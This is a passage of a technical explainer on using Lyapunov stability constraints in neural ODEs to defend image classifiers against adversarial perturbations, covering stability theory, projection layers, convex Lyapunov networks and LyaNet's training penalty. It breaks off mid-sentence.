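# Lyapunov stability constraints as a defence of neural networks against input perturbations

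## What is a Lyapunov function, and why might one protect a neural network?

A Lyapunov function is a kind of energy for a moving system. It gives every state of the system a number, which is zero at a resting point and positive everywhere else, and which falls as long as the system is moving. Finding such a function proves that the system settles at the resting point, without solving the equations of motion. The idea comes from a thesis that the Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov defended in 1892. It drew little attention for decades, until Cold War engineers found that it worked for aerospace guidance systems, whose equations were too nonlinear for other methods.

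Some neural networks also compute through an internal state that changes over time, and researchers have proposed Lyapunov functions to defend them against small, malicious changes to the input. If the Lyapunov function has to decrease until the state reaches a resting point, then a slightly altered input should end up at the same resting point as the original and receive the same answer. Kang, Ding and colleagues (2021) proposed one such network in *Stable Neural ODE with Lyapunov-Stable Equilibrium Points for Defending Against Adversarial Attacks* and compared the effect to a noise filter. Whether the defence works depends on how large the change is and on which starting states lead to which resting points, so both need exact definitions.

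### Small changes that fool a classifier

An input perturbation is a small change to an input, and it is adversarial when someone chooses it to cause an error. Researchers first described the problem in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They found that they could alter a network's prediction almost at will by making an imperceptible, carefully chosen change to a test image. The altered images, which they named adversarial examples, often caused errors in other networks too, including networks trained on different data.

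To quantify "imperceptible", researchers measure the perturbation with a norm and set a limit on it, written ε. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single value in the input. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a limit of 8/255 lets an attacker change every colour value in the image by up to 8 of its 255 steps. The L2 norm is the Euclidean length of the perturbation (the square root of the sum of the squared changes), so an attacker can make larger changes to a few pixels or smaller changes to all of them within the same limit.

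These two limits are hard to compare by eye. CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, has 3,072 values per image. A perturbation that changes every value by the full 8/255 has an L2 length of about 1.74. The customary L2 limit for these images is 0.5, which is a little over 2/255 per value when spread evenly. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), which compares 186 defended models with undefended ones, accordingly treats the L2 setting as the weaker threat. For the larger photographs in ImageNet, the customary L-infinity limit is 4/255.

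*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) explains why such small changes matter using a single linear unit, which multiplies each of n inputs by a weight and adds up the results. If an attacker raises each input with a positive weight by ε and lowers each input with a negative weight by ε, the sum shifts by εmn, where m is the average magnitude of the weights. The shift grows with the number of inputs, so it can be large for a large image even though each input changes by only ε. Random noise of the same size shifts the sum much less because its effects on the sum mostly cancel.

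Goodfellow and colleagues used this argument to design an attack, the fast gradient sign method, which moves each pixel by ε in whichever direction raises the network's loss. With ε = 0.007, the smallest step in an 8-bit image, the attack changed the label that a large image classifier of the time, GoogLeNet, gave to an ImageNet picture. On handwritten digits, a much larger ε of 0.25 raised a simple classifier's error rate to 99.9%.

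Clean accuracy is the share of correct answers on unchanged inputs, and robust accuracy is the share on inputs altered by a stated attack. The most widely studied defence is adversarial training, in which the network is trained on attacked inputs. In Bunzel's data, which cover models published up to 2024, the most robust CIFAR-10 model under the 8/255 limit has a clean accuracy of 93.6% and a robust accuracy of 75.28% against AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. The average over 98 such models is 87.49% clean and 53.44% robust, while the best undefended model has a clean accuracy of 99.5%. The most robust model is therefore about six points less accurate on clean images than the best undefended one, and it still misclassifies about a quarter of the images under attack. This leaves a new kind of defence plenty of room for improvement, though even matching the best existing model would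 be demanding.

### From layers to a differential equation

Lyapunov's theory applies to things that move, so the network's computation has to become a motion. Residual networks are already close to one. Each layer of a residual network adds a correction to the hidden state h:

hₙ₊₁ = hₙ + f(hₙ, θₙ)

where θₙ stands for the weights of layer n. This has the same form as Euler's method, the simplest way of solving a differential equation numerically: work out the current velocity, take a short step along it, repeat. Chen, Rubanova and colleagues (2018), in *Neural Ordinary Differential Equations*, asked what happens as the layers become more numerous and the steps smaller. In the limit the hidden state follows

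dh/dt = f(h(t), t, θ)

from time 0 to time T, and a numerical solver finds h(T) to whatever accuracy the user requests. This is a neural ODE. On handwritten digits their version had a test error of 0.42%, against 0.41% for a residual network with nearly three times as many parameters.

Results about neural ODEs do not generally carry over to ordinary residual networks. Sander, Ablin and Peyré (2022), in *Do Residual Neural Networks discretize Neural Ordinary Differential Equations?*, showed that a residual network need not be close to any neural ODE unless its layers vary smoothly with depth. In one of their examples, the weights alternate between +1 and −1 from layer to layer, and each of N layers adds its squared weight divided by N. Starting from zero, the network ends at 1, while the differential equation obtained by interpolating the weights ends at 1/3. Trajectories of a neural ODE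 also never cross, but Sander and colleagues trained a 300-layer residual network whose trajectories did. A proof of stability for the differential equation therefore applies only to a network that follows that equation.

Even then, the solver has to take small enough steps. Ehrhardt, Murari and Sherry (2025), in *Stable neural networks and connections to continuous dynamical systems*, give the example dx/dt = −x, whose exact solutions all shrink towards zero. An Euler step of length s multiplies x by 1 − s, so the computed solution grows if s exceeds 2. In their example of a frictionless oscillator, the true energy is constant, but each Euler step multiplies the computed energy by 1 + s².

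The usual design has three parts. A feature extractor φ, an ordinary network, turns the input x into a starting state, h(0) = φ(x). The dynamics f then carry h(0) to h(T), and a classifier ψ computes the prediction from that final state, ŷ = ψ(h(T)). *LyaNet* (Jimenez Rodriguez, Ames and Yue, 2022) and *Learning Aligned Stability in Neural ODEs Reconciling Accuracy with Robustness* (Luo, Zou and Huang, 2025) both use this design, the latter with an 18-layer residual network as the feature extractor. (Deep equilibrium models, whose output is a fixed point that a root-finding solver locates directly, are closely related.) The stability theory concerns h, but the attacker changes x, and the feature extractor may turn a small change in the pixels into a large change in the starting state.

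Ordinary training does not specifically encourage stable motion, because the loss depends only on where the state ends, not on the path it takes. Jimenez Rodriguez and colleagues illustrate the consequence with two networks that perform almost identically on the same two-dimensional toy task. In the conventionally trained network, parts of the flow point towards the wrong class, and the dynamics are especially sensitive around the starting states, so a small perturbation there can change the predicted class. In the network they trained with a Lyapunov condition, the flow leads smoothly to the correct class.

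### What it means for a resting point to be stable

From here on, f depends only on the state, not on time, a case that Kang and colleagues also study. An equilibrium is then a state p with f(p) = 0, so a trajectory that starts at p stays there. Stability concerns trajectories that start near p, and "stable" has several meanings of increasing strength.

An equilibrium p is stable in Lyapunov's sense if trajectories that start close to it stay close. Precisely, for every distance r > 0 there is a distance s > 0 such that any trajectory starting within s of p remains within r of p for all later time. The equilibrium is asymptotically stable if every trajectory that starts close enough also converges to p. It is exponentially stable if those trajectories converge at least exponentially fast, meaning that for some positive constants K and a, their distance to p at time t is at most K·e^(−at)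 times their initial distance.

The weakest of these notions is useless as a defence. The MIT course notes *Underactuated Robotics* give the example dx/dt = 0, where nothing moves. Every state is a stable equilibrium, since whatever starts nearby stays nearby, but perturbations never shrink. Kang and colleagues used the same example against TisODE, an earlier defence that relied on ODE trajectories not crossing and added a penalty to keep the state from drifting late in the computation. These dynamics satisfy both conditions, yet they pass the attacker's perturbation to the classifier unchanged.

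Convergence without stability would also give poor protection. Some systems have trajectories that start near the equilibrium and move far away before returning, which is why asymptotic stability requires both properties. A network stops at time T, when its state might still be far from the equilibrium.

The region of attraction of p is the set of all starting states from which trajectories converge to p. If it is the whole space, p is globally asymptotically stable. *Learning Locally Stable Neural ODEs and Their Regions of Attraction* (Harting, Johansson and colleagues, 2026) lists its standard properties: it is open and connected, trajectories that start inside never leave, and its boundary consists of trajectories. Openness matters most here, because it means that a small enough displacement from any state inside the region still leads to p. The definition does not give the size of this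 margin, which may be almost zero near the boundary. Deriving a certified radius from it, meaning a size of input perturbation below which the prediction provably cannot change, takes further assumptions.

### Lyapunov's direct method

Checking any of these definitions directly would mean following infinitely many trajectories for an infinite time. Lyapunov's direct method replaces that with a condition on single states. Take a smooth function V with V(p) = 0 and V(h) > 0 at every other state in some neighbourhood of p. By the chain rule, V changes along a trajectory at the rate

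dV/dt = ∇V(h) · f(h)

where ∇V is the gradient of V, the direction in which V rises fastest. The right-hand side depends only on the current state. If it is never positive near p, then p is stable. If it is strictly negative everywhere near p except at p itself, then p is asymptotically stable.

Consider a sublevel set of V, the set of states where V is below some value k. On its edge the gradient of V points straight outward, so a velocity that makes V fall must point inward. A trajectory that starts in the set therefore stays there, and as V keeps falling, it moves into smaller and smaller sublevel sets. So a bounded sublevel set on which V falls everywhere except at p lies inside the region of attraction and gives an inner estimate of it, though often a cautious one.

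A network stops at a finite time, so the speed of the fall matters as well. Suppose that for some constant c > 0

dV/dt ≤ −cV

along the trajectory. Multiply V by e^(ct) and differentiate the product:

d/dt [e^(ct)V] = e^(ct)(dV/dt + cV) ≤ 0

The product never increases, so its value at time t is at most its value at time 0, which is V(0). Dividing by e^(ct) gives

V(t) ≤ V(0)e^(−ct)

With c = 5 and T = 1, for instance, less than 1% of the initial V is left when the network stops. Jimenez Rodriguez and colleagues turn this into a bound on distance by requiring V to lie between a and b times the distance to p, for positive constants a and b. The distance at time t is then at most (b/a)e^(−ct) times the distance at the start. If this bound holds for both the clean and the perturbed starting states with the same p, both end near p and so near each other, and a classifier that varies smoothly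 around p will give nearly the same output for both.

### One equation with two resting points

A single equation shows both how this can work and how it can fail. Let x now stand for a one-dimensional hidden state that follows

dx/dt = x − x³

The right-hand side is zero at −1, 0 and +1. Between 0 and 1 it is positive, so x rises towards +1, and above 1 it is negative, so x falls back towards +1. The negative side mirrors this. Thus +1 and −1 are asymptotically stable, and their regions of attraction are the positive and negative numbers respectively. The unstable equilibrium at 0 is the only point on the boundary between the two regions.

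A natural candidate for a Lyapunov function at +1 is the squared distance, V = (x − 1)². Its rate of change is

dV/dt = 2(x − 1)(x − x³) = −2x(1 + x)V

because x − x³ factors into −x(x − 1)(x + 1). For every positive x other than 1 this is negative, and 2x(1 + x) plays the part of c. It equals 4 at x = 1 and 1.5 at x = 0.5, but only 0.22 at x = 0.1, and it goes to zero at the edge. No single c serves the whole region of attraction.

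A trajectory from 0.5 moves right, where the rate only increases, so c = 1.5 holds along the whole trajectory. The bound then guarantees that by time 3 the state is within about 0.053 of +1, while the true distance is about 0.004. The guarantee is correct but rather loose, which is common when one constant must hold over a whole stretch of the motion.

For −1 < x < 0 the same formula is positive, so V rises and the state moves away from +1. Below −1, V falls, but the state settles at −1, where V is still 4, and never reaches +1. A falling V proves convergence only inside a sublevel set where V keeps falling until it reaches zero. Here the largest such set is 0 < x < 2, much smaller than the true region of attraction, which contains every positive number.

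The equation has an exact solution, x(t) = x(0)/√(x(0)² + (1 − x(0)²)e^(−2t)), so it is easy to see what becomes of a perturbation. Treat one state in each pair as clean and the other as perturbed:

| Starting states | Distance at time 0 | At time 1 | At time 3 | At time 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 and 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.12 | 0.003 | below 0.0001 |
| 0.1 and 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.70 | 0.03 |
| 0.1 and −0.1 | 0.20 | 0.53 | 1.79 | 2.00 |

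The largest of the three perturbations, from 0.8 to 0.5, almost disappears by time 3. The one from 0.1 to −0.1 is smaller, but it crosses the edge of a region of attraction, and the dynamics amplify it roughly ninefold before the two states settle at opposite resting points. Stable dynamics shrink a perturbation that stays inside a region of attraction but amplify one that crosses out of it. *Tracking Finite-Time Lyapunov Exponents to Robustify Neural ODEs* (2026) similarly describes a successful attack on a neural ODE as a tiny initial difference that grows along the trajectory until the two inputs land in different classes.

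In the middle row, both states lie in the region of attraction of +1 and eventually converge, but the gap between them first grows almost eightfold because the state that started at 0.01 is slow to leave the edge of that region. A network that stopped at time 3 would therefore pass two very different states to the classifier.

A classifier that labels a state "A" when x is above 0.65 and "B" otherwise gives the starting states 0.8 and 0.5 different labels. If it is applied at time 3 instead, it labels both "A", along with every other starting state above about 0.043. The dynamics have in effect moved the decision boundary from 0.65 almost to the edge of the region of attraction. This helps if class A inputs start on the positive side and well away from zero. If the threshold were zero, the dynamics would not change any labels, because no trajectory crosses zero. Any robustness the dynamics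 add comes from where they put the boundary relative to the data.

Researchers have built classifiers on this equation. *Stable Attractors for Neural networks classification via Ordinary Differential Equations (SA-nODE)* (2023) starts from a double-well potential γ(x² − a²)² for each component of the state, with minima at +a and −a. With a = 1 and γ = 1/4, gradient descent on that potential gives dx/dt = x − x³. N uncoupled components have 2^N stable resting points, one for every combination of signs. The paper then couples the components and plants one chosen attractor per class. *Approximating velocity fields with planted point attractors via Neural-ODE for classification purposes* (2026) also fixes the attractors in advance and lets a neural ODE learn the flow between them, so that training shapes the regions of attraction.

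### What the defence needs

A Lyapunov function V can protect a classifier only if V decreases. A learned f is not guaranteed to satisfy dV/dt ≤ −cV by itself, so the designer has to build the inequality into the network or penalise violations during training. The inequality also has to hold at the states an attacker can reach, which may be states that no training example visited.

The classes need separate equilibria, because if one equilibrium attracts the whole space, the dynamics erase the differences between classes along with the attacker's perturbation. Separate equilibria are only a partial remedy. Kang and colleagues point out that the equilibria of different classes may lie close together, which leaves each with a small safe neighbourhood. Luo and colleagues attribute the accuracy that existing defences lose to a related problem, a mismatch between the regions of attraction and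 the classifier's decision boundaries. They offer this diagnosis in support of a rival design, but the threshold at 0.65 shows that the boundary of a region of attraction can be far from the decision boundary.

The perturbed features must also start in the right region. If the feature extractor stretches distances by at most a factor L, an input perturbation of size ε moves h(0) by at most Lε, so the unperturbed h(0) must lie more than Lε from the region's edge. Neither a decreasing V nor well-separated equilibria limit L. The feature extractor is an ordinary network, vulnerable to the same accumulation of tiny changes that Goodfellow and colleagues described, and it runs before the stable dynamics begin.

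## How can a network be built so that a learned Lyapunov function must decrease?

Finding a Lyapunov function for existing dynamics is hard. *Learning Stable Deep Dynamics Models* (Manek and Kolter, 2020) instead changes the dynamics to suit the function. One neural network proposes a velocity at each state, another defines V, and a fixed formula corrects the proposed velocity wherever V would not fall fast enough. Training adjusts both networks together. Because the formula is part of the model, it acts at every state, including those absent from the training data, even before training.

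In what follows the equilibrium is at h = 0, f̂ is the proposed velocity and f is the corrected one.

### The smallest sufficient correction

The corrected velocity has to satisfy

∇V(h) · f(h) ≤ −cV(h)

At any given state, V(h) is just a number and ∇V(h) just a vector, so this is a linear inequality in the velocity. The velocities that satisfy it fill a half-space, which is everything on one side of a flat boundary perpendicular to ∇V. If f̂ is already in the half-space, it can stay as it is. If not, the nearest allowed velocity lies straight across the gap, on the boundary, and the way there runs along −∇V. So write f = f̂ − λ∇V and choose λ so that the condition only just holds:

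∇V · f̂ − λ|∇V|² = −cV

which gives

λ = (∇V · f̂ + cV) / |∇V|²

The numerator is the violation, the amount by which f̂ misses the required decrease. When it is negative there is nothing to correct. The function ReLU(t), which equals t for positive t and zero otherwise, covers both cases in one line:

f = f̂ − ∇V · ReLU(∇V · f̂ + cV) / |∇V|²

This is the projection. Automatic differentiation can handle every term in it, so ordinary gradient descent can train the whole model.

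Take V = |h|², the state h = (1, 0), the proposed velocity f̂ = (1, 1) and c = 1. Then V = 1 and ∇V = (2, 0). The proposed velocity would raise V at the rate 2, whereas the condition demands a rate of −1 or lower, so the violation is 3. Dividing by |∇V|² = 4 gives λ = 0.75, and

f = (1, 1) − 0.75 · (2, 0) = (−0.5, 1)

Now ∇V · f = −1 = −cV, so the condition holds with equality, as it does whenever the projection changes the proposed velocity. If the network had proposed (−1, 1), V would already have been falling at a rate of 2, and the formula would have left the velocity unchanged.

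The projection leaves the second component at 1. It never changes motion along a level set of V, so the state can circle the equilibrium at any speed as long as V also decreases. Ehrhardt and colleagues describe a simpler construction without a learned V. It sets f = A(h)h, where a network outputs the matrix A(h) and a constraint keeps h · A(h)h negative for every nonzero h. The squared distance |h|² then changes at the rate 2h · A(h)h and must fall. This needs no projection, but it forces every trajectory to move closer to the equilibrium at every moment, whereas a learned V can let a trajectory move away temporarily.

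### A Lyapunov function with one flat point

The projection divides by |∇V|², so it is undefined where ∇V = 0. At such a state dV/dt is zero whatever the velocity, so no correction can make V decrease. This is harmless at the equilibrium, where the state should stop anyway, but ∇V must be nonzero everywhere else.

*PolarNet* (Zhong, Ye and colleagues, 2026) gives the example V = x² + sin²(πx), which is zero at the origin and positive elsewhere, as a Lyapunov function should be. But it also has a local maximum near x = 0.56 and a local minimum near x = 0.90, so a state that starts at 0.95 and moves downhill stops at that minimum instead of reaching the origin. An unconstrained neural network can easily learn a shape like this.

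Manek and Kolter ruled it out by making V convex, meaning that its graph never rises above the straight line between two of its points. A smooth convex function can be flat only where it reaches its minimum. They took the network for this from Amos, Xu and Kolter (2016), in *Input Convex Neural Networks*, who had designed it for a different purpose, making predictions by minimising a network's output over some of its inputs. Its layers are

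z₁ = σ(W₀h + b₀)

zᵢ₊₁ = σ(Uᵢzᵢ + Wᵢh + bᵢ)

and the last layer has a single output, g(h). The weights Uᵢ, which connect one hidden layer to the next, may not be negative. The activation σ has to be convex and non-decreasing, as ReLU is. The weights Wᵢ and biases bᵢ are free.

Each layer is therefore convex in h. The first layer's input, W₀h + b₀, is affine (linear plus a constant) and hence convex. A convex non-decreasing function of a convex function is also convex, so every entry of z₁ is convex in h. In later layers, sums of convex functions with non-negative weights are convex, and adding the affine term Wᵢh + bᵢ keeps them convex whatever the signs of the entries of Wᵢ. Applying σ preserves convexity again, and repeating these steps through the remaining layers shows that g is convex.

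Both restrictions are needed to guarantee convexity. A weight of −1 turns the convex function |h| into −|h|, which is not convex. The square t² is convex but decreases for negative t, so applying it to the convex function h² − 1 can break convexity. The result is (h² − 1)², the non-convex double well for the equation with two resting points.

In an ordinary network, hidden units can carry a copy of the input to a later layer, which may then use it with either sign. Non-negative weights between layers restrict this, so Amos and colleagues added the connections Wᵢh, which feed the input directly to each layer. They called the restriction on the weights "somewhat restrictive", though stacked layers of this kind can approximate any convex function. The network is convex in its input but not in its weights, so training it is no easier than training any other network.

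A convex g may still have its minimum in the wrong place. Removing the biases would fix the minimum at zero but would exclude many convex functions, and finding the minimum in order to shift it would mean solving an optimisation problem throughout training. Manek and Kolter instead defined

V(h) = σ(g(h) − g(0)) + η|h|²

where η is a small positive constant. Subtracting g(0) makes V(0) = 0. To see what the outer σ does, suppose that h is one-dimensional and g(h) = (h − 1)², with its minimum at 1. Then g(h) − g(0) = h² − 2h, which is negative between 0 and 2. The outer σ cuts these negative values off at zero, leaving only ηh² in that stretch. The quadratic term makes V strictly positive away from the origin and gives it a slope where the first term is flat. The sum is convex, and its only minimum is now at zero.

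The choice of σ needs some care, because ordinary ReLU has a kink at zero. V would inherit the kink, its gradient would jump there, and the corrected velocity would jump with it. Manek and Kolter rounded the corner with a short piece of parabola:

- σ(t) = 0 for t ≤ 0
- σ(t) = t²/(2d) for 0 < t < d
- σ(t) = t − d/2 for t ≥ d

The pieces meet with equal values and slopes. Softplus, the usual smooth substitute for ReLU, would not work as the outer function because its value at zero is not zero.

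Convexity is enough to exclude extra flat points, but it is not necessary, and it limits V to functions whose level sets have no dents. Manek and Kolter avoid this limit by bending the space with an invertible network F before applying g. Bending cannot create a new minimum of g, but it can produce a curved valley that climbs as it leads back towards the origin. The quadratic term, which does not pass through F, falls in that direction, so its slope might cancel the valley's and leave a flat point.

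PolarNet avoids the problem by setting V(h) = |Ψ(h)|², where Ψ is a smooth network with a smooth inverse and Ψ(0) = 0. The gradient of V is 2JᵀΨ(h), where J is the Jacobian of Ψ. Because J is invertible, the gradient is zero only at the origin. Zhong and colleagues also proved that every asymptotically stable equilibrium has a Lyapunov function with a single flat point, and that under a mild condition any such function has the form |Ψ(h)|². Requiring V to be convex therefore excludes some stable dynamics, even though stability doesn't require convexity.

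*Learning Stable and Passive Neural Differential Equations* (2024) uses a related V whose inner network g is bi-Lipschitz, meaning that it neither stretches nor shrinks distances by more than fixed factors. If g never shrinks a distance to less than μ times its original length, then V = ½|g(h) − g(0)|² satisfies |∇V|² ≥ 2μ²V. The gradient therefore cannot become tiny while V is large, which keeps the projection from dividing by a number close to zero.

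### What follows for any weights

In Manek and Kolter's construction the bound V(h(t)) ≤ V(h(0))e^(−ct) holds from every starting state. As before, it becomes a bound on distance once V lies between two multiples, here of |h|². The lower one is η|h|², straight from the definition. For the upper one, suppose that g changes by at most L times the distance moved. The smoothed ReLU never exceeds t²/(2d) for positive t, so V is at most M|h|² with M = L²/(2d) + η. Chaining the inequalities gives

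η|h(t)|² ≤ V(h(t)) ≤ V(h(0))e^(−ct) ≤ M|h(0)|²e^(−ct)

and therefore

|h(t)| ≤ √(M/η) · |h(0)| · e^(−ct/2)

Every trajectory therefore converges exponentially to the single equilibrium, for any finite weights of the two networks. Manek and Kolter illustrated this with untrained networks, whose flows curve in odd ways but all end at the origin.

The state converges exponentially for any weights, but the bound may be weak at time T, when the network stops. With L = 1, d = 0.1 and η = 0.001, the factor √(M/η) is about 71. For c = 5 and T = 1, as in the earlier example, the bound still allows the state to end almost six times as far from the equilibrium as it started. This can happen if V has a long, narrow valley, because the state can move outwards along the valley while V decreases.

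The projection can also make the velocity discontinuous at the equilibrium. Suppose the state is one-dimensional, V = h², and the network proposes a velocity of 1 everywhere. Just left of zero, this velocity already lowers V fast enough, so the projection leaves it at 1. Just right of zero, the projection replaces it with −ch/2, which is close to zero. The velocity therefore jumps from 1 to 0 at the equilibrium. Harting and colleagues raise the general form of this objection against later projections of the same type. The factor ∇V/|∇V|² grows without limit near the equilibrium, so the corrected dynamics may lose the regularity that guarantees a unique solution. Their own design subtracts f̂(0) from the proposed velocity, so that the proposed velocity is zero at the equilibrium, and puts conditions on how V behaves nearby.

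Manek and Kolter tested the method on physical systems and video. They trained a model to predict a damped pendulum with eight links. Its error shrank towards the end of the simulation, as the true and modelled pendulums both came to rest, while the error of an unconstrained network kept growing. They also generated video textures by moving a state through a 320-dimensional space and decoding each position into a frame. The unconstrained version soon diverged and produced a static image, while the stable one kept generating realistic frames. These results show that the constraint keeps the model stable without ruining its predictions. The tests did not include attacked images, so they do not show whether the constraint makes a network robust.

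### Finite steps can undo the guarantee

The inequality holds for the exact solution of the differential equation, but a computer takes steps. In the worked case the state is (1, 0) and the corrected velocity is (−0.5, 1). An Euler step of length s leads to (1 − 0.5s, s), where

V = 1 − s + 1.25s²

The exact solution is guaranteed to satisfy V ≤ e^(−s). After a step of 0.1, V is 0.9125, slightly above the bound of 0.9048, and any step longer than 0.8 raises V above its starting value. The sideways motion causes this, since it leaves V unchanged only for an instant, and a straight step along the tangent of a circle ends outside the circle.

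An accurate solver does not necessarily make V decrease. Hernández-Solano and Atencia (2022), in *Numerical methods that preserve a Lyapunov function for Ordinary Differential Equations*, compared standard Runge–Kutta solvers with a method designed to preserve V on the unforced Duffing equation, a textbook nonlinear oscillator. Some of the standard runs settled into oscillations that the real system does not have, and in others the energy failed to decrease. Hernández-Solano and Atencia regard these failures as worse than an equilibrium that visibly becomes unstable. The equilibrium can appear stable under local analysis even though the regions of attraction around it have changed, and those regions determine a classifier's answer.

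Their remedy builds the decrease into the step. They replace ∇V by a "discrete gradient" D, a vector that depends on both the old state h and the new state h′ and satisfies

D · (h′ − h) = V(h′) − V(h)

The step is h′ − h = sAD, where A is a matrix for which D · AD is negative whenever D is not zero. Since V(h′) − V(h) = D · (h′ − h), the step changes V by sD · AD, so V falls for every step length s unless D is zero. For dx/dt = −x, the simplest version multiplies x by (1 − s/2)/(1 + s/2), which reduces its magnitude even at step lengths where Euler's method diverges. However, h′ appears on both sides of the equation, so each step generally requires solving for it. V also need not fall at the rate c. With s = 10, the simplest version multiplies x by −2/3, while the exact solution shrinks to less than a ten-thousandth of its starting value.

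A network can also drop the differential equation and constrain its steps directly. Lawrence, Forbes and colleagues (2021), in *Almost Surely Stable Deep Dynamics*, require that each step leave at most a fraction β of V. If the proposed next state y breaks this rule, they multiply it by

γ = βV(h)/V(y)

Scaling y by γ always meets the target when V is convex, because γy lies on the line from 0 to y, where V(γy) ≤ γV(y). It often reduces V more than necessary. With V = |h|², h = (1, 0), y = (2, 1) and β = 0.5, the formula gives γ = 0.1 and V drops to 0.05, a tenth of the 0.5 that the rule allows. For a V that is not convex, Lawrence and colleagues search numerically for the γ that meets the target exactly, which would be about 0.32 in this example. Both versions shrink the whole state, including any sideways motion, so they interfere more than the projection does, but their guarantee covers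 the steps that the computer actually takes.

This matters for the image classifiers. Luo and colleagues used a projected neural ODE as one of the baselines for their own method, and ran the solver with an error tolerance of 0.1 during training and 0.001 during validation. The computed trajectory follows the one described by the theorem only roughly, especially at the looser tolerance.

### The cost on CIFAR-10

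Luo and colleagues also timed the models. All the models used the same type of residual network as a feature extractor, and the experiments ran on one consumer graphics card.

| Model | Training, seconds per epoch | Inference, seconds per epoch | Parameters, millions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residual network alone | 23.09 | 0.688 | 11.2 |
| Plain neural ODE | 35.39 | 1.196 | 11.4 |
| Neural ODE with projection | 57.94 | 4.160 | 11.6 |

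With the projection, training takes about 1.6 times as long as for a plain neural ODE, and inference about 3.5 times as long. Most of the plain model's time goes into the residual network, which the projection does not affect. If we subtract that time as a rough correction, the ODE part of the network takes nearly three times as long in training and nearly seven times as long in inference.

Luo and colleagues attribute the extra computation time to the solver, which has to apply the projection at every step. The method adds few parameters, so model size doesn't explain the slowdown. Each projection requires V and its gradient as well as f̂, and training has to differentiate through that gradient. The projection must also stay in place after training, unlike a penalty in the loss, because without it V is not guaranteed to decrease. Memory use barely changes, at 0.2418 GB compared with 0.2405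 GB.

Clean accuracy was 90.03%, against 91.45% for the plain neural ODE, a modest loss.

### From global to local stability

Requiring global convergence is a more serious limitation than slower inference, because it excludes dynamics that a designer may want. The earlier example, dx/dt = x − x³, has stable resting points at −1 and +1. Suppose a network's proposed velocity is exactly this, and V = (x − 1)² with c = 1. At x = −1, the proposed velocity is zero, V is 4 and its slope is −4, so the violation is 4 and the projection changes the velocity to +1. At x = 0, the old border between the two regions, the velocity becomes +0.5. The projection has removed the resting point at −1, and every state now travels to +1, whatever its class.

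No choice of V or c repairs this, because a system with two resting points is not globally stable. Harting and colleagues therefore give up global stability and learn a region of attraction together with the dynamics. Their starting point is an equation of the Soviet mathematician Vladimir Zubov, whose solution is a Lyapunov function that reaches 1 exactly at the edge of the region of attraction. Let v be the unit vector in the direction of ∇V. Their "Zubov projection layer" is

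f = f̂ − v(v · f̂) − vω(1 − V²)

where ω is another learned function, zero at the equilibrium and positive elsewhere. Manek and Kolter's formula steps in only when there is a violation. This one always removes the part of f̂ that points along ∇V and puts a prescribed descent in its place. The removed part and the sideways part make no contribution to dV/dt, which leaves

dV/dt = −|∇V| · ω · (1 − V²)

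V decreases along trajectories where V < 1, stays constant where V = 1, and increases where V > 1. Trajectories on the surface V = 1 therefore stay on it, and the region of attraction is exactly the set where V < 1.

For example, if V = |h|²/4 and ω = |h|, that set is a disc of radius 2. At h = (1, 0), the proposed velocity (1, 1) becomes (−0.94, 1), which points inwards. At (2, 0), it becomes (0, 1), which is tangent to the circle. Farther out, the state moves away.

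Harting and colleagues use the squared output of a bi-Lipschitz network as V, so the region need not be convex. They prove that the layer can approximate any sufficiently smooth dynamics with an exponentially stable equilibrium, to any accuracy, on any closed and bounded part of its region of attraction around the equilibrium. The proof assumes networks flexible enough to approximate every admissible V and ω, and it is still an open question whether the networks they use are that flexible. During training, they fit the observed trajectories inside the current region and add two penalties. One enlarges the region when a trajectory from outside enters it, and the other shrinks it when a trajectory from inside escapes.

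The tests used three two-dimensional systems. The learned region correctly classified 96.5% to 98.8% of the states as converging or not. An older method based on polynomials, which used the system's equations, classified 64.8% to 93.3% correctly, but its region never included a state that diverges. On the harder of two Van der Pol oscillators, the median relative error of the predicted trajectories was 0.078, against 0.653 for Manek and Kolter's globally stable model. The means were much closer, at 0.524 and 0.571, because the new method modelled some trajectories badly. On a model of two electrical machines, the globally stable model had the lower median error, 0.002 against 0.014. A small change makes that system globally stable, so the stronger constraint did little harm there.

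This design is attractive as a defence because checking whether a hidden state is safe takes only one evaluation of V. If V(h(0)) is below 1, the exact trajectory converges to the equilibrium, though it may converge too slowly for a network that stops at time T, since the factor 1 − V² is almost zero near the edge of the region. The design has never been tested on images or against attacks. It also has only one equilibrium, with one region around it, while a classifier needs several. Harting and colleagues leave systems with several equilibria to future work.

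## Can a training penalty replace the projection?

The projection is part of the network, so it has to work on inputs whose labels are unknown. It can make V decrease, but it cannot choose a V that is lowest at the correct class. Jimenez Rodriguez and colleagues object that in stable models such as Manek and Kolter's, the state converges but nothing directs it to the correct prediction, so enforcing stability can reduce accuracy.

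Labels are known during training, so LyaNet can give each training example a Lyapunov function that depends on its label. It adds a penalty wherever that function does not decrease fast enough. After training, the penalty is no longer used, and the model is an ordinary neural ODE.

### The classification loss as a Lyapunov function

A classifier's training loss already measures how wrong a state is, so LyaNet uses it as V:

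V_y(h) = L(ψ(h), y)

Here ψ is the classifier, y is the correct label and L is the cross-entropy loss, −log p_y, where p_y is the probability the network gives to y. If V_y falls towards zero, p_y approaches 1.

Cross-entropy needs one repair first. A classifier turns scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which never gives exactly 1 for finite scores. The loss is therefore never zero, and a state that kept lowering it would have to run off to infinity. Jimenez Rodriguez and colleagues subtract a small constant γ and cut off the negative values:

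L = max(0, −log p_y − γ)

This loss does reach zero at a finite state. The constant γ can be as small as the computer's rounding error, so the training code ignores it. The truncated loss is zero throughout the region where p_y is at least e^(−γ). V_y = 0 therefore means that the answer is right, but not that the state is at one particular equilibrium. The paper also uses a bound on distance, which would require this region to contain only one state.

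Suppose there are two classes and h holds their scores. At h = (0, 0), both classes have probability 0.5. If class 1 is correct, V is log 2, about 0.69, and its gradient is (−0.5, 0.5). With c = 1, V must fall at a rate of at least 0.69. The velocity (1, −1) lowers it at a rate of 1, which is enough. The velocity (1, 0) also raises the probability of class 1 but lowers V at a rate of only 0.5. If class 2 is correct, the gradient changes sign, and (1, −1) raises V at a rate of 1.

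No single velocity at the origin can suit both labels, so in LyaNet the velocity also depends on the input, f(h, x, t). In the main version, every trajectory starts at the origin, and an 18-layer residual network uses the image to set the dynamics. The state has one dimension per class. An attacker who changes the image therefore changes the dynamics instead of the starting state.

### The penalty and what zero loss proves

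At a single state, the penalty is

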